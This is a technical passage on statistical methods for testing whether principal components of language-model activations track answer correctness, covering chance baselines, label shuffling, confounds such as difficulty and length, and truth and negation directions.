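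The pairs are not independent, because each example appears in many of them. Take one correct example and two incorrect ones. By symmetry, the correct one has the highest score with probability 1/3. Two pairs that share an example therefore have a covariance of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Each pair shares an example with n₁ + n₂ − 2 others, so the variance of the number of pairs ranked correctly is

n₁n₂ [1/4 + (n₁ + n₂ − 2)/12] = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12.

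Dividing by (n₁n₂)² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the AUROC under chance:

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)].

With 50 correct and 50 incorrect examples, the AUROC of a component unrelated to correctness has a standard deviation of √(101/30,000), or about 0.058. The distribution is close to normal, and a normal variable lies 0.80 standard deviations from its mean on average. Picking the better sign on the test data therefore gives an average AUROC of 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.058, or about 0.546, from noise alone.

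The largest of 640 independent standard normal values averages about 3.11. With a standard deviation of 0.058, the best of 640 uninformative components would therefore reach 0.5 + 3.11 × 0.058, or about 0.68. With 500 examples in each class, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the best would reach about 0.56.

| Choice made on the test data | 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 500 correct, 500 incorrect |
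|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better sign of one component | 0.546 | 0.515 |
| Best of 640 components, signs fixed in advance | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Best of 640 components and both signs | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Many published detectors score between 0.6 and 0.7, so with a small test set, selection alone could produce a result that looks publishable.

Uneven classes make this worse. With 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, the standard deviation is 0.097, and the best of 640 would reach about 0.80. The smaller class largely determines the precision, so adding correct answers would hardly help.

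### Shuffling the labels

The 640 tests are not independent. Because each layer only adds to the activation it receives, a component in layer 15 often has a close counterpart in layer 16 that gives the examples almost the same scores. If one matches the labels by luck, the other will too.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found such a pattern with probes trained on labelled data. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC peaked at 0.726 in layer 23, but its interval (0.708 to 0.745) overlapped those of most neighbouring layers, so the best layer was hardly distinguishable from those around it.

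Because of this overlap, the best of the 640 components will usually score lower by chance than the formula suggests. The difference depends on the model, and researchers can measure it by shuffling the labels as follows.

1. Reassign the correctness labels at random, keeping any grouping by question or pair.
2. Repeat every choice that used labels, including the sign, layer and component.
3. Record the AUROC that this procedure would have reported.
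4. Repeat B times, and compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so the overlap between layers stays the same too. The researcher needs to repeat the selection after each shuffle, because choosing the best component with the real labels and then shuffling the labels for that component alone would ignore the chance that a search across components finds a good match by luck.

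A label-shuffling test takes little compute with PCA, because the components don't depend on the labels. The researcher computes the scores once, then recalculates only the AUROCs for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for labelled probes and estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

Vicidomini applied the method to 45 pairs of true and false statements, using the leading direction of the difference vectors as the axis. The highest held-out AUROC across layers was 0.938. Vicidomini then swapped the labels at random within pairs 200 times, repeating the whole layer search each time. The shuffled results averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664, and none reached 0.938. The p-value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. This is strong evidence against chance, but 0.938 is a slightly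 optimistic estimate because it comes from the best layer, and shuffling corrects only the p-value for that choice.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared 42 famous names with 42 invented ones in four Polish language models. For a single score chosen in advance, the formula puts the 95th percentile under chance at about 0.60. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and selected the best layer again each time, the 95th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.74. The real scores were 0.95 or above, far above both thresholds, but a score of 0.68 would have passed only the first.

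A researcher who reports the best layer's result with real labels should compare it with the best layer's result under shuffled labels, because averaging the shuffled results over all layers gives a misleadingly low threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled correctness labels for medical answers. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The results with real labels were between 0.71 and 0.77, above both shuffled values.

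A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but difficulty or answer length could still account for the match.

### Random directions

Shuffling the labels shows what score to expect if the labels were unrelated to the activations. This baseline is easy to beat when correct and incorrect outputs differ in many ways, because almost any direction then separates them somewhat. Scoring random directions against the real labels gives a harder baseline.

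Yen found that random directions in Qwen2.5-7B scored over a much wider range than the formula predicts. The model had split biographies into individual claims, and some biographies contained an altered year. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. For a direction unrelated to these labels, the formula gives a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.59, but at the last layer, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

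The range is so wide because the two groups' average activations are far apart. Let δ be the vector between the averages and W the variance within each group, summed over all d dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the averages is about z|δ|/√d, where z is a standard normal variable, and the standard deviation within each group is about √(W/d). The gap is therefore about z|δ|/√W standard deviations, which does not depend on d. If |δ| equals √W and the scores are normal, 95% of random directions have AUROCs between 0.08 and 0.92. If |δ| is a tenth of √W, the range is 0.44 to 0.56, before sampling noise.

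Yen's probe scored 0.98 at the last layer. After correction for testing 21 layers, it was significantly better than random directions drawn uniformly (p = 0.02), but not significantly better than random directions drawn to follow the covariance of the claims' activations (p = 0.15). Directions drawn the second way tend to have higher variance. Principal components also have high variance, by construction, so the second comparison is fairer for PCA. A component could beat uniform random directions only because high-variance directions in general score better.

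Random directions do not always separate classes this well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested ten random directions per layer on separating 100 evaluation prompts from 100 ordinary user conversations, and their AUROCs stayed near 0.5 at every layer in six models. The average was bound to be near 0.5, because a random direction is as likely to be drawn as its reverse. The narrow spread is more informative, although ten draws per layer are too few to measure the extremes.

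### The model's own probabilities

A component that predicts correctness may add no information beyond what is in the model's output. Tran compared four ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones, using 195 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.564 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.852 |
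| Labelled probe on activations, held-out questions | 0.848 |

A component with an AUROC of 0.80 would compare well with the stated confidence, but token probabilities, where available, predict correctness better without any need to examine the activations. Similarly, Brzezinka found that label-free activation measures were no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token at separating correct from hallucinated answers about famous athletes.

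To compare a component with such a baseline, a researcher should compute both AUROCs on each bootstrap sample and take an interval for their difference. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is reliable, because both scores depend on the same easy and hard questions. A component with the same AUROC as the baseline may still be useful if it detects errors that the baseline misses. The researcher can test this by checking whether the component ranks correct answers above incorrect ones among answers with similar output probabilities.

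The baseline also has to be good. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LAT on BigCodeBench, the models' probabilities did far worse than guessing, so beating them on that benchmark proved little.

### Whether the same component comes back

A component should also reappear when the researcher repeats PCA on a different sample of questions. It may not, because components with nearly equal variance can swap places or rotate into each other.

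Suppose two components have true variances λ₁ and λ₂, and the researcher fits PCA on n examples. For normally distributed data, sampling error rotates the estimated components within their shared plane by an angle with a standard deviation of roughly

√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians.

With 200 examples and variances of 2 and 1, the formula gives 0.1 radians, or about 6°. With variances of 1.05 and 1, it gives 1.45 radians, or 83°. The approximation no longer holds at such large angles, but it correctly indicates that the data barely determine the two directions. The data determine only the plane that contains both.

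A rotation can make a signal look weaker than it is. If one component has an AUROC of 0.90 and another with the same variance has an AUROC of 0.50, a 45° rotation produces two components that each score about 0.78. In another sample, the component that scores 0.90 might appear at a different index. A claim such as "PC3 represents correctness" would then fail to replicate even though the model represents correctness equally clearly in both samples.

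Matching components between samples by the absolute value of their cosine similarity is therefore better than matching them by rank. When several components have similar variances, the researcher can compare the spaces they span. If the columns of A and B are the same k components from two samples, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces, and values near 1 mean that the spaces agree. Finding the correctness direction within a stable space still requires labels.

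Vicidomini also tested the axis's stability by giving every pair equal weight, so that pairs with large differences could not dominate the fit. In four models, the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.966 to 0.984 with the original. This suggests that a few extreme pairs did not create the axis, but it doesn't show whether new pairs would produce a similar one.

A component that recurs across samples does not necessarily track correctness, since one that follows vector length would also recur. When the model generated the claims again, the AUROC of Yen's probe varied little at any given layer, with standard deviations of at most 0.025, but its average ranged from 0.29 to 0.97 across layers. Yen points out that any fixed direction has a fixed AUROC at each layer, so repeatable scores are not evidence of a signal.

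### Why a coloured plot is not enough

Papers often plot the activations on two components and colour each point by correctness, but such plots can hide a real signal. In one of Vicidomini's plots, true and false statements formed overlapping clouds, although the horizontal axis alone had an AUROC of 0.795. If both groups were normally distributed, that AUROC would put their averages only 1.2 standard deviations apart, and together they would look like a single cloud. A plot of PC1 and PC2 also leaves out any signal in later components, such as the one Schouten and Bloem found in PC4.

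Plots can also suggest a signal that isn't there. Twenty components per layer give 190 possible pairs, so a model with 32 layers gives 6,080 possible plots, and a paper may show only the most striking one. If the plot shows the same examples that the researcher used to choose the components, it isn't an independent test. Plots are still useful for spotting outliers and clusters that need explaining, but the evidence that a component tracks correctness has to come from the AUROC on the test set.

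## Ruling out difficulty, length and surface form

A component can predict correctness far better than chance and still represent something else. Models answer easy questions correctly more often than hard ones, so a component that represents difficulty will predict correctness. A component that represents length will also predict correctness if the failed answers are mostly fragments or long chains of reasoning tend to go wrong.

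Most of the evidence on this comes from labelled probes, but it applies at least as strongly to unsupervised components. Training on labels tends to make a probe ignore variation that doesn't help predict them. PCA picks out the directions of largest variance without using labels, and differences between questions are often among the largest in the data. If a researcher then keeps the component that best matches the labels, that component may well track the question rather than the answer. Contrast pairs largely avoid the difficulty problem because both members contain the same question. Methods that score a model's own free-form answers, such as HaloScope, lack this protection.

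### How a difficulty score passes for a correctness score

Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A component that is high for every easy question and low for every hard one depends only on difficulty, not on the answer given. But 75% of the right answers come from easy questions, compared with 12.5% of the wrong ones. A random right answer therefore scores higher than a random wrong one 66% of the time and ties with it 31% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.81.

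Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall AUROC as

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between.

The first term compares right and wrong answers to the same question, the second compares answers to different questions, and λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives all answers to a question the same value, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the overall AUROC reflects only comparisons between questions. Sampling more answers per question hardly changes this, because with 100 questions and the same number of answers to each, λ is at most 1%. The researcher therefore has to compute the within-question AUROC separately.

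To measure how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut ranked 192,315 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without using their text, scoring each by the share of other solutions to the same problem that were correct. Although 92% of the problems had only one other solution, the AUROC was 0.873. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the same method gave 0.917 for Llama-3.3-70B. Bulut reports that published results for probes on reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95, so a score in that range isn't evidence that a probe has found anything about the individual answer.

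Several controls can narrow down the explanation.

| Control | What a surviving signal rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the component to a baseline of question features | Those features as the full explanation | Difficulty that the features miss |
| Compare answers to the same question | Anything fixed by the question | The answer's length, wording or timing |
| Add the component to a baseline of visible answer features | Those features as the full explanation | Visible cues outside the baseline |
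| Remove length by regression | A straight-line effect of length | A curved effect of length |
| Shuffle labels among activations at the same token position | Position as the full explanation | Other properties that vary with correctness |
| Include old but obscure questions, and test on old questions alone | The cutoff date as the explanation | How well known the facts are |

### Adding internal signals to a difficulty baseline

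Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on mathematics problems, and fixed the analysis before looking at the test results. The baseline predicted success from the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five counts from its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens of reasoning, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token and how much its last-layer activations changed from one token to the next. On 33 held-out runs, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to 0.167, so the test detected no information beyond difficulty and the other baseline features.

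This is weak evidence that there was no gain to find, since the interval also includes a substantial gain. The baseline already ranked the 16 Gemma runs perfectly, so improvement was possible mainly among the 17 Ministral runs. The 15 summaries also discard most of the information in the activations, so a principal component could have done better.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model received facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a labelled probe on activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and tested it only on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On 1,164 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, against 0.530 for a baseline of token probabilities. Adding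 six features of the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, raised the baseline to 0.681. Combining the activations with this larger baseline gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

PCA can distort this kind of comparison. In earlier versions of the study, Kirin put 24,576 activation coordinates and a few other features into a single PCA. The other features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one dataset), so the combined probe scored the same as a probe on the activations alone. On the 1,164 questions, that method would have shown a gain of about 0.002 instead of 0.053. Kirin now applies PCA only to the activations and adds the other features afterwards.

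### Comparing answers to the same question

Right and wrong answers to the same question share a topic, prompt and difficulty, so comparing them controls for all three. Bulut used this comparison to examine a published finding that activations from the first few tokens predict whether a solution will succeed. The data were 256 solutions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 mathematics problems. A labelled probe on the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to the 0.84 in the original study, but only 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. The within-problem estimate uses 5,632 solutions to the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, so it is much more precise than the test on 33 runs.

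Kirin made the same comparison on the logic questions and found a signal. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features.

| Study | Model and task | Tokens of reasoning | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
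| Bulut | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466–0.527) |
| Bulut | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494–0.555) |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, logic | 48 | 0.683 | 0.740 (0.636–0.831) |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, school mathematics | 96 | 0.632 | 0.53 (0.450–0.613) |
| Kirin | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 32 | 0.653 | 0.57 (0.462–0.673) |

The logic result in Ouro-RLTT shows that a within-question signal can exist, but the signal did not clearly carry over to school mathematics or to a closely related model. It may also reflect how soon the model will settle on an answer. In 78% of the dataset's 237 right–wrong pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs in this group correctly, but only 52% of the others, which is close to chance. This explanation is plausible but not secure, because Kirin ran the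 check after seeing the main result and the second group has only 52 pairs. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same text ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly, so similar accuracy was possible without the activations.

Researchers can build the same control into PCA without labels. They sample several answers to each question and subtract the question's average activation from each answer's activation. This removes anything that shifts the activations of all the answers to a question equally. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong then contribute nothing to the variance due to correctness. PCA on the centred activations could still find length or wording, because these vary between answers to the same question.

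Bulut trained a labelled probe on activations centred in this way. It scored 0.490 within problems after four tokens and at most 0.556 across the ten points tested. Separate probes for each problem did well after four tokens in only three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered with little or no reasoning.

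### What failed answers look like

The text of an answer often shows that it is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. They compared labelled probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. In transfer tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, while the probes scored 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two brought no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without activations.

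The activations added a little more in a study of larger models that write long solutions to hard mathematics problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe trained on labels in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Eleven text features, such as how often the model checks its work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The difference was reliable, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved predictions, so the probe captured some information that the features did not.

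The same study compared probes with a rule based only on length in a different task, finding the step at which a failing solution becomes unrecoverable, meaning that new continuations from there almost never reach the right answer. The rule always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length, which works fairly well because these steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through in the 4B model. A probe trained to find the step failed to beat the rule in any of ten runs, each tested on the same 2,289 failed solutions. This doesn't mean that length predicts correctness better than the probe does. The probe's training labels were also noisy because they came from only a few continuations at each step. Averaging five probes did beat the rule in one of two training setups, so the activations may contain more information about the failing step than a single probe recovered.

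Refusals often have a distinctive surface form, which PCA can pick up without labels. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, recorded activations in Qwen3-1.7B just before it began each answer. A classifier using only the first two principal components separated refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, against 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". Nearly all the refusals opened with the words "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei passed a labelled refusal direction from the last layer through the model's output step, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". If a marking scheme counts refusals as incorrect, a leading component could match the correctness labels by predicting the first word of the answer.

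### Length and position

To remove the effect of length, the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the component's score from the answer's length, then computes the AUROC of the residuals. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* does this with five variables at once, covering the solution's length, the form of the answer and the problem's difficulty.

Linear regression on length can miss a curved relationship between length and a score. Suppose right answers are all about 200 tokens long, and wrong answers are equally often about 20 or 380 tokens long. A score that measures how far an answer's length is from the average would separate right from wrong perfectly. But the best-fitting line of that score against length is flat, so the regression removes nothing. HaloScope's score squares each coordinate, so it could behave this way if a leading component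 followed length. Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the problem, but leaves fewer answers to compare.

Token position is another possible confound when the data include activations from many points in each answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step solution into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then gave the right answer. Activations from early in a solution led to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

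Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained the same kind of probe on two sets of artificial labels. In one, all activations at a given position shared a random label, so a probe could predict the label only by detecting the position. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between the labels and the activations. Averaged over 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the random labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position explains only a small part of the probe's success.

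Their labels describe what a copied activation can do in another run, not whether the model's own answer was right. But shuffling labels within positions works for any label attached to individual tokens. If the researcher records activations only at the last token of each answer, that token's position depends on the answer's length, so the length controls apply instead.

### Dates

Some datasets combine well-known older facts with events from after the model's training cutoff. The model gets most questions about the older facts right and most questions about the later events wrong, so a component that tracks dates will appear to track correctness. Kazei's 784-question dataset, ConfabQA, also includes obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong, so an early date does not imply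 a correct answer in this dataset.

The wording of a question alone predicted whether it came from before or after the cutoff with 94% to 95% accuracy. In predicting correctness, a labelled probe on the activations beat the best question-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points overall and 3.0 points on questions from before the cutoff. On the obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points worse.

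On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, the activation probe beat the baseline by 24.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B. A confound that explains the signal in one model therefore may not explain it in another.

### When the labels create the signal

Careless automatic marking can make correctness labels depend on an answer's form. Villuri and colleagues first marked their models' conclusions by keyword overlap. With these labels, the probes had an AUROC of 0.856 in transfer tests, but the ten visible features scored 0.870, so the probes' score isn't good evidence of an internal correctness signal. When two language models judged the same answers for meaning, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5% under the strict standard. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so activations that reflect these will predict it. Testing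 on new questions doesn't expose the error, because the same rule marks those answers too.

Kirin found a different fault in the labels for school mathematics problems. When the model could write at most 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers from which the marking script could extract a result were correct. Many of the original "errors" were therefore unfinished answers, and a component that tracked long solutions would have looked like an error detector. In the same experiment, Kirin cut each text where the reference answer first appeared, to keep that answer out of the probe's input. Where a text ended then depended on whether it contained the right number, so the cut carried information about the label.

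Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would catch most of these faults. The researcher can also put refusals and unfinished answers in their own categories, then check whether the component still separates right from wrong among complete answers.

### Designing the confounds out

Villuri and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the form of the output couldn't reveal correctness. They gave each model a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises, allowing only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 test cases, although half the conclusions were wrong. A probe trained on its activations with correctness labels still separated right from wrong conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on new logical structures.

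Part of this score came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. Removing the premises only lowered the AUROC to about 0.82, even though nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without seeing the premises. A cleaner test used wrong conclusions that had the same words as the right ones but with the roles swapped. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

To remove plausibility as a cue altogether, they used a task about movement on a grid, where each wrong final position was the correct one for another path. The proposed position alone gave an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. With the path included, the probe scored 0.704 for paths of two or three steps and 0.581 for longer ones.

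This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correctness signal that surface form doesn't explain. But the experiment used statements supplied to the model, so the result may not extend to errors in the model's own answers. The probe also used labels, and PCA, which doesn't, might have ranked the same signal too low to notice.

### What the controls can remove by mistake

Researchers sometimes want to find difficulty itself. Difficulty depends on the model, and a model's activations may represent how well it handles a given kind of question. This would be useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for such a direction when they predicted success before the model answered. Any direction of this kind has a within-question AUROC of 0.5 by construction, which is a problem only for a claim that it detects errors in individual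 answers.

The choice of difficulty measure also affects what the control removes. Controlling for question length or human-rated difficulty leaves in differences due to the model's own strengths and weaknesses, while controlling for the model's measured success rate removes most of these differences, including any that its activations represent.

Controls can also remove a cause of errors from the comparison. In Kirin's logic task, the model may get some answers wrong because it settles on a conclusion before finishing the proof. Comparing only answers where the model reached its conclusion at the same point would then hide a real warning sign. Controlling for length has the same problem when a model fails because it stops reasoning too soon.

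Within-question comparisons also leave out every question that the model always gets wrong. Kirin's 73 held-out pairs came from 43 of the 326 held-out questions. If a model always repeats a misconception, it never produces the right answer needed for a pair, so this control can't test whether a component would flag the mistake. Contrast pairs can test this because the researcher supplies both answers.

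## Working out what the other components represent

An AUROC near 0.5 means only that a component doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones across the whole dataset. The component may still represent something the researcher needs to know about, such as the prompt's topic or layout. It may even be related to truth in a way that the overall AUROC doesn't capture.

### From examples to a tested name

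Looking at a few high-scoring texts and choosing a name is quick but unreliable. A more careful procedure has five steps.

1. Read texts from both ends of the component and from the middle, with the correctness labels hidden. The proposed property should be weak or balanced in the middle.
2. Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, along with its closest rivals. "High when something bad happens" makes predictions, but "captures tone" hardly does.
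3. Correlate the scores with every property on record, such as length, topic, date, token position, vector length and the last word.
4. Write new pairs of texts that differ only in the proposed property, and check that the scores differ as predicted.
5. Give fresh pairs of texts to someone who hasn't seen the scores, and ask which text in each pair scores higher.

Step 3 searches through many properties, so some correlations will look meaningful by chance. With 200 texts and 30 unrelated properties, the largest correlation averages about 0.17 in absolute value. The last step is the hardest to pass by luck, since someone guessing has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 35 of 50 pairs right. The pairs should come from the whole range of scores, because even a vague hypothesis can be enough to tell the extremes apart.

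Extreme examples make a property look more important to a component than it is. Suppose a component has a correlation of 0.5 with sentiment, and both are normally distributed. More than nine in ten of the texts in the top 1% of component scores will have above-average sentiment. A reader who saw only those texts would probably name the component "sentiment", although sentiment explains only a quarter of its variance.

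### Sentiment in COPA

COPA questions give an event and ask which of two choices is the more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem formed contrast pairs by ending each prompt once with "choice 1" and once with "choice 2", and recorded the activation at the answer. The top direction from their method, DRC, predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time in Llama-2-7B. To find out what the direction represented, they read the questions with the largest scores along it and some with scores near zero.

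| Event | Higher-scoring choice | Lower-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist ran an experiment | She faked her data (3.91) | She confirmed her theory (−2.94) |
| A host served dinner | The guests went hungry (3.23) | The guests were gracious (−2.25) |
| A smoke alarm sounded | Someone burnt dinner (3.06) | Someone lit a candle (−2.18) |
| A shirt shrank | Someone bleached it (1.69) | Someone put it in the dryer (−2.16) |
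| A driver pressed the gas pedal | Both choices near zero (0.04 and 0.33) | |

The unpleasant choice scores higher in all ten of the strong examples listed. In the weak examples, the two choices are about equally unpleasant. One of these questions is about a suicide, but its scores are still near zero, so the direction seems to reflect how much the choices differ in unpleasantness rather than the mood of the whole question.

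Sentiment is a plausible name, but the evidence for it comes from reading examples. Schouten and Bloem don't report how well sentiment predicts the scores across the dataset. The correctness labels largely rule out "unlikely event" as an alternative name, even though the unpleasant choice is also the less plausible one in seven of the ten strong examples. The less plausible choice is the wrong answer in COPA, so a direction that followed plausibility would have scored well above or well below 50%.

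Another rival interpretation, "conflict or misconduct", is harder to exclude because many of the high-scoring choices involve someone behaving badly, such as stalking a woman or ripping a page out of a book. New questions could test this by offering a sad event that is nobody's fault, which should score high if the component represents sentiment but not if it represents misconduct.

The second DRC direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs (68%). Plain PCA on the difference vectors gave a similar pattern, with 54% for PC1 and 71% for PC2. Llama-2-7B therefore has some information about the right answers, which a researcher who tested only the leading direction would have missed. The second eigenvalue stood out from the rest, which gave Schouten and Bloem a reason to examine that direction before looking at its accuracy, but they still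 needed labels to learn that it was related to truth.

### Truth and negation

A component can be closely related to truth and still have an AUROC of 0.5 if the relationship reverses between two groups of texts. Negation produces exactly this effect. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and added a negated version of each. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and modelled it as

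a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower if they are negated. Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares, using the truth labels.

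Four statements about one city show how the two directions behave.

| Statement | Truth | Score along t_G | Score along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |
| Paris is in Japan | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | + | − |

Each end of t_P has one true and one false statement, so its overall AUROC is 0.5. But its AUROC is 1 for the affirmative statements alone and 0 for the negated ones alone, because it separates true from false perfectly in both groups and in opposite directions. On topics left out of the fitting, the measured AUROCs of t_P were near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, while those of t_G were near 1 for both.

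A researcher can detect such reversals by computing the AUROC separately within groups, such as affirmative and negated statements or different question formats. There are many possible groupings, though, and trying more of them makes it more likely that one will show a reversal by chance, so a reversal found in one set of labelled examples needs to be confirmed in another.

The overall AUROC of t_P also depends on the mix of affirmative and negated statements. If a fraction f of the statements are affirmative, and truth is equally common in both groups, a noiseless score along t_P has an overall AUROC of f. With 90% affirmative statements, which seems realistic for much ordinary text, a component unaffected by the word "not" would have an AUROC of 0.90. It would look like a good truth detector unless negated statements were tested separately.

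The same model explains why directions found from affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. For affirmative statements, p is 1, so the difference between true and false lies along t_G + t_P. For negated statements it lies along t_G − t_P. How well the affirmative direction separates negated statements therefore depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the two vectors are equally long, the affirmative direction doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones. This would explain the reversal that Vicidomini found in an axis computed from affirmative statements.

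### How much of the variance this covers

Bürger and colleagues report that two principal components, which closely match t_G and t_P, account for over 60% of the variance after preprocessing. In the raw activations, they account for only about 10%.

The preprocessing first subtracts each dataset's average, which removes differences in topic and sentence structure. It then replaces the true statements in each dataset with their average and does the same for the false ones, which removes nearly all the variation unrelated to truth. The 60% is therefore a share of the truth-related variance, and computing it requires labels. Without labels, PCA on the raw activations would have to separate the same two directions from all the other variation.

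Even so, the 60% is good evidence that topics share a common structure. Six topics in two forms give 12 datasets, each with a true and a false average. After centring, the two averages in each dataset are equal and opposite, so the 24 points can vary along at most 12 directions. If truth had an unrelated direction of equal strength in every dataset, any two components would account for about 17% of the variance. The two leading components also had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P.

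Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements in German, did not produce a third large component. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models. After they removed both directions from the activations, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it did not work for other topics. Such a direction may represent a property that happens to accompany truth in one dataset.

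Schouten and Bloem replicated the main finding in 2025 with their own method, DRC. For each city, they used four statements, combining affirmative or negated wording with the correct or an incorrect country, and took the differences between all six pairs. In Llama-2-7B, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third separated affirmative from negated statements.

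The second direction has the same pattern of scores as t_P, so this replicates the original result in a different model with a different calculation. The replication is narrower than the original, since it covers only statements about cities and the evidence is a pair of plots. The calculation uses every pair, so it doesn't require knowing which country is correct, although the people who wrote the statements had to know.

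### Several names for the same scores

"Polarity-sensitive truth", "truth before negation" and "the city and the country often appear together in text" all predict the same score for every statement in the table above. Paris and France, for example, are strongly associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Testing these names against each other requires a statement for which they predict different scores. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but links two closely associated places, so it should score high if the component tracks association and low if it tracks truth before negation. More statements about cities and their correct countries would not help distinguish the names.

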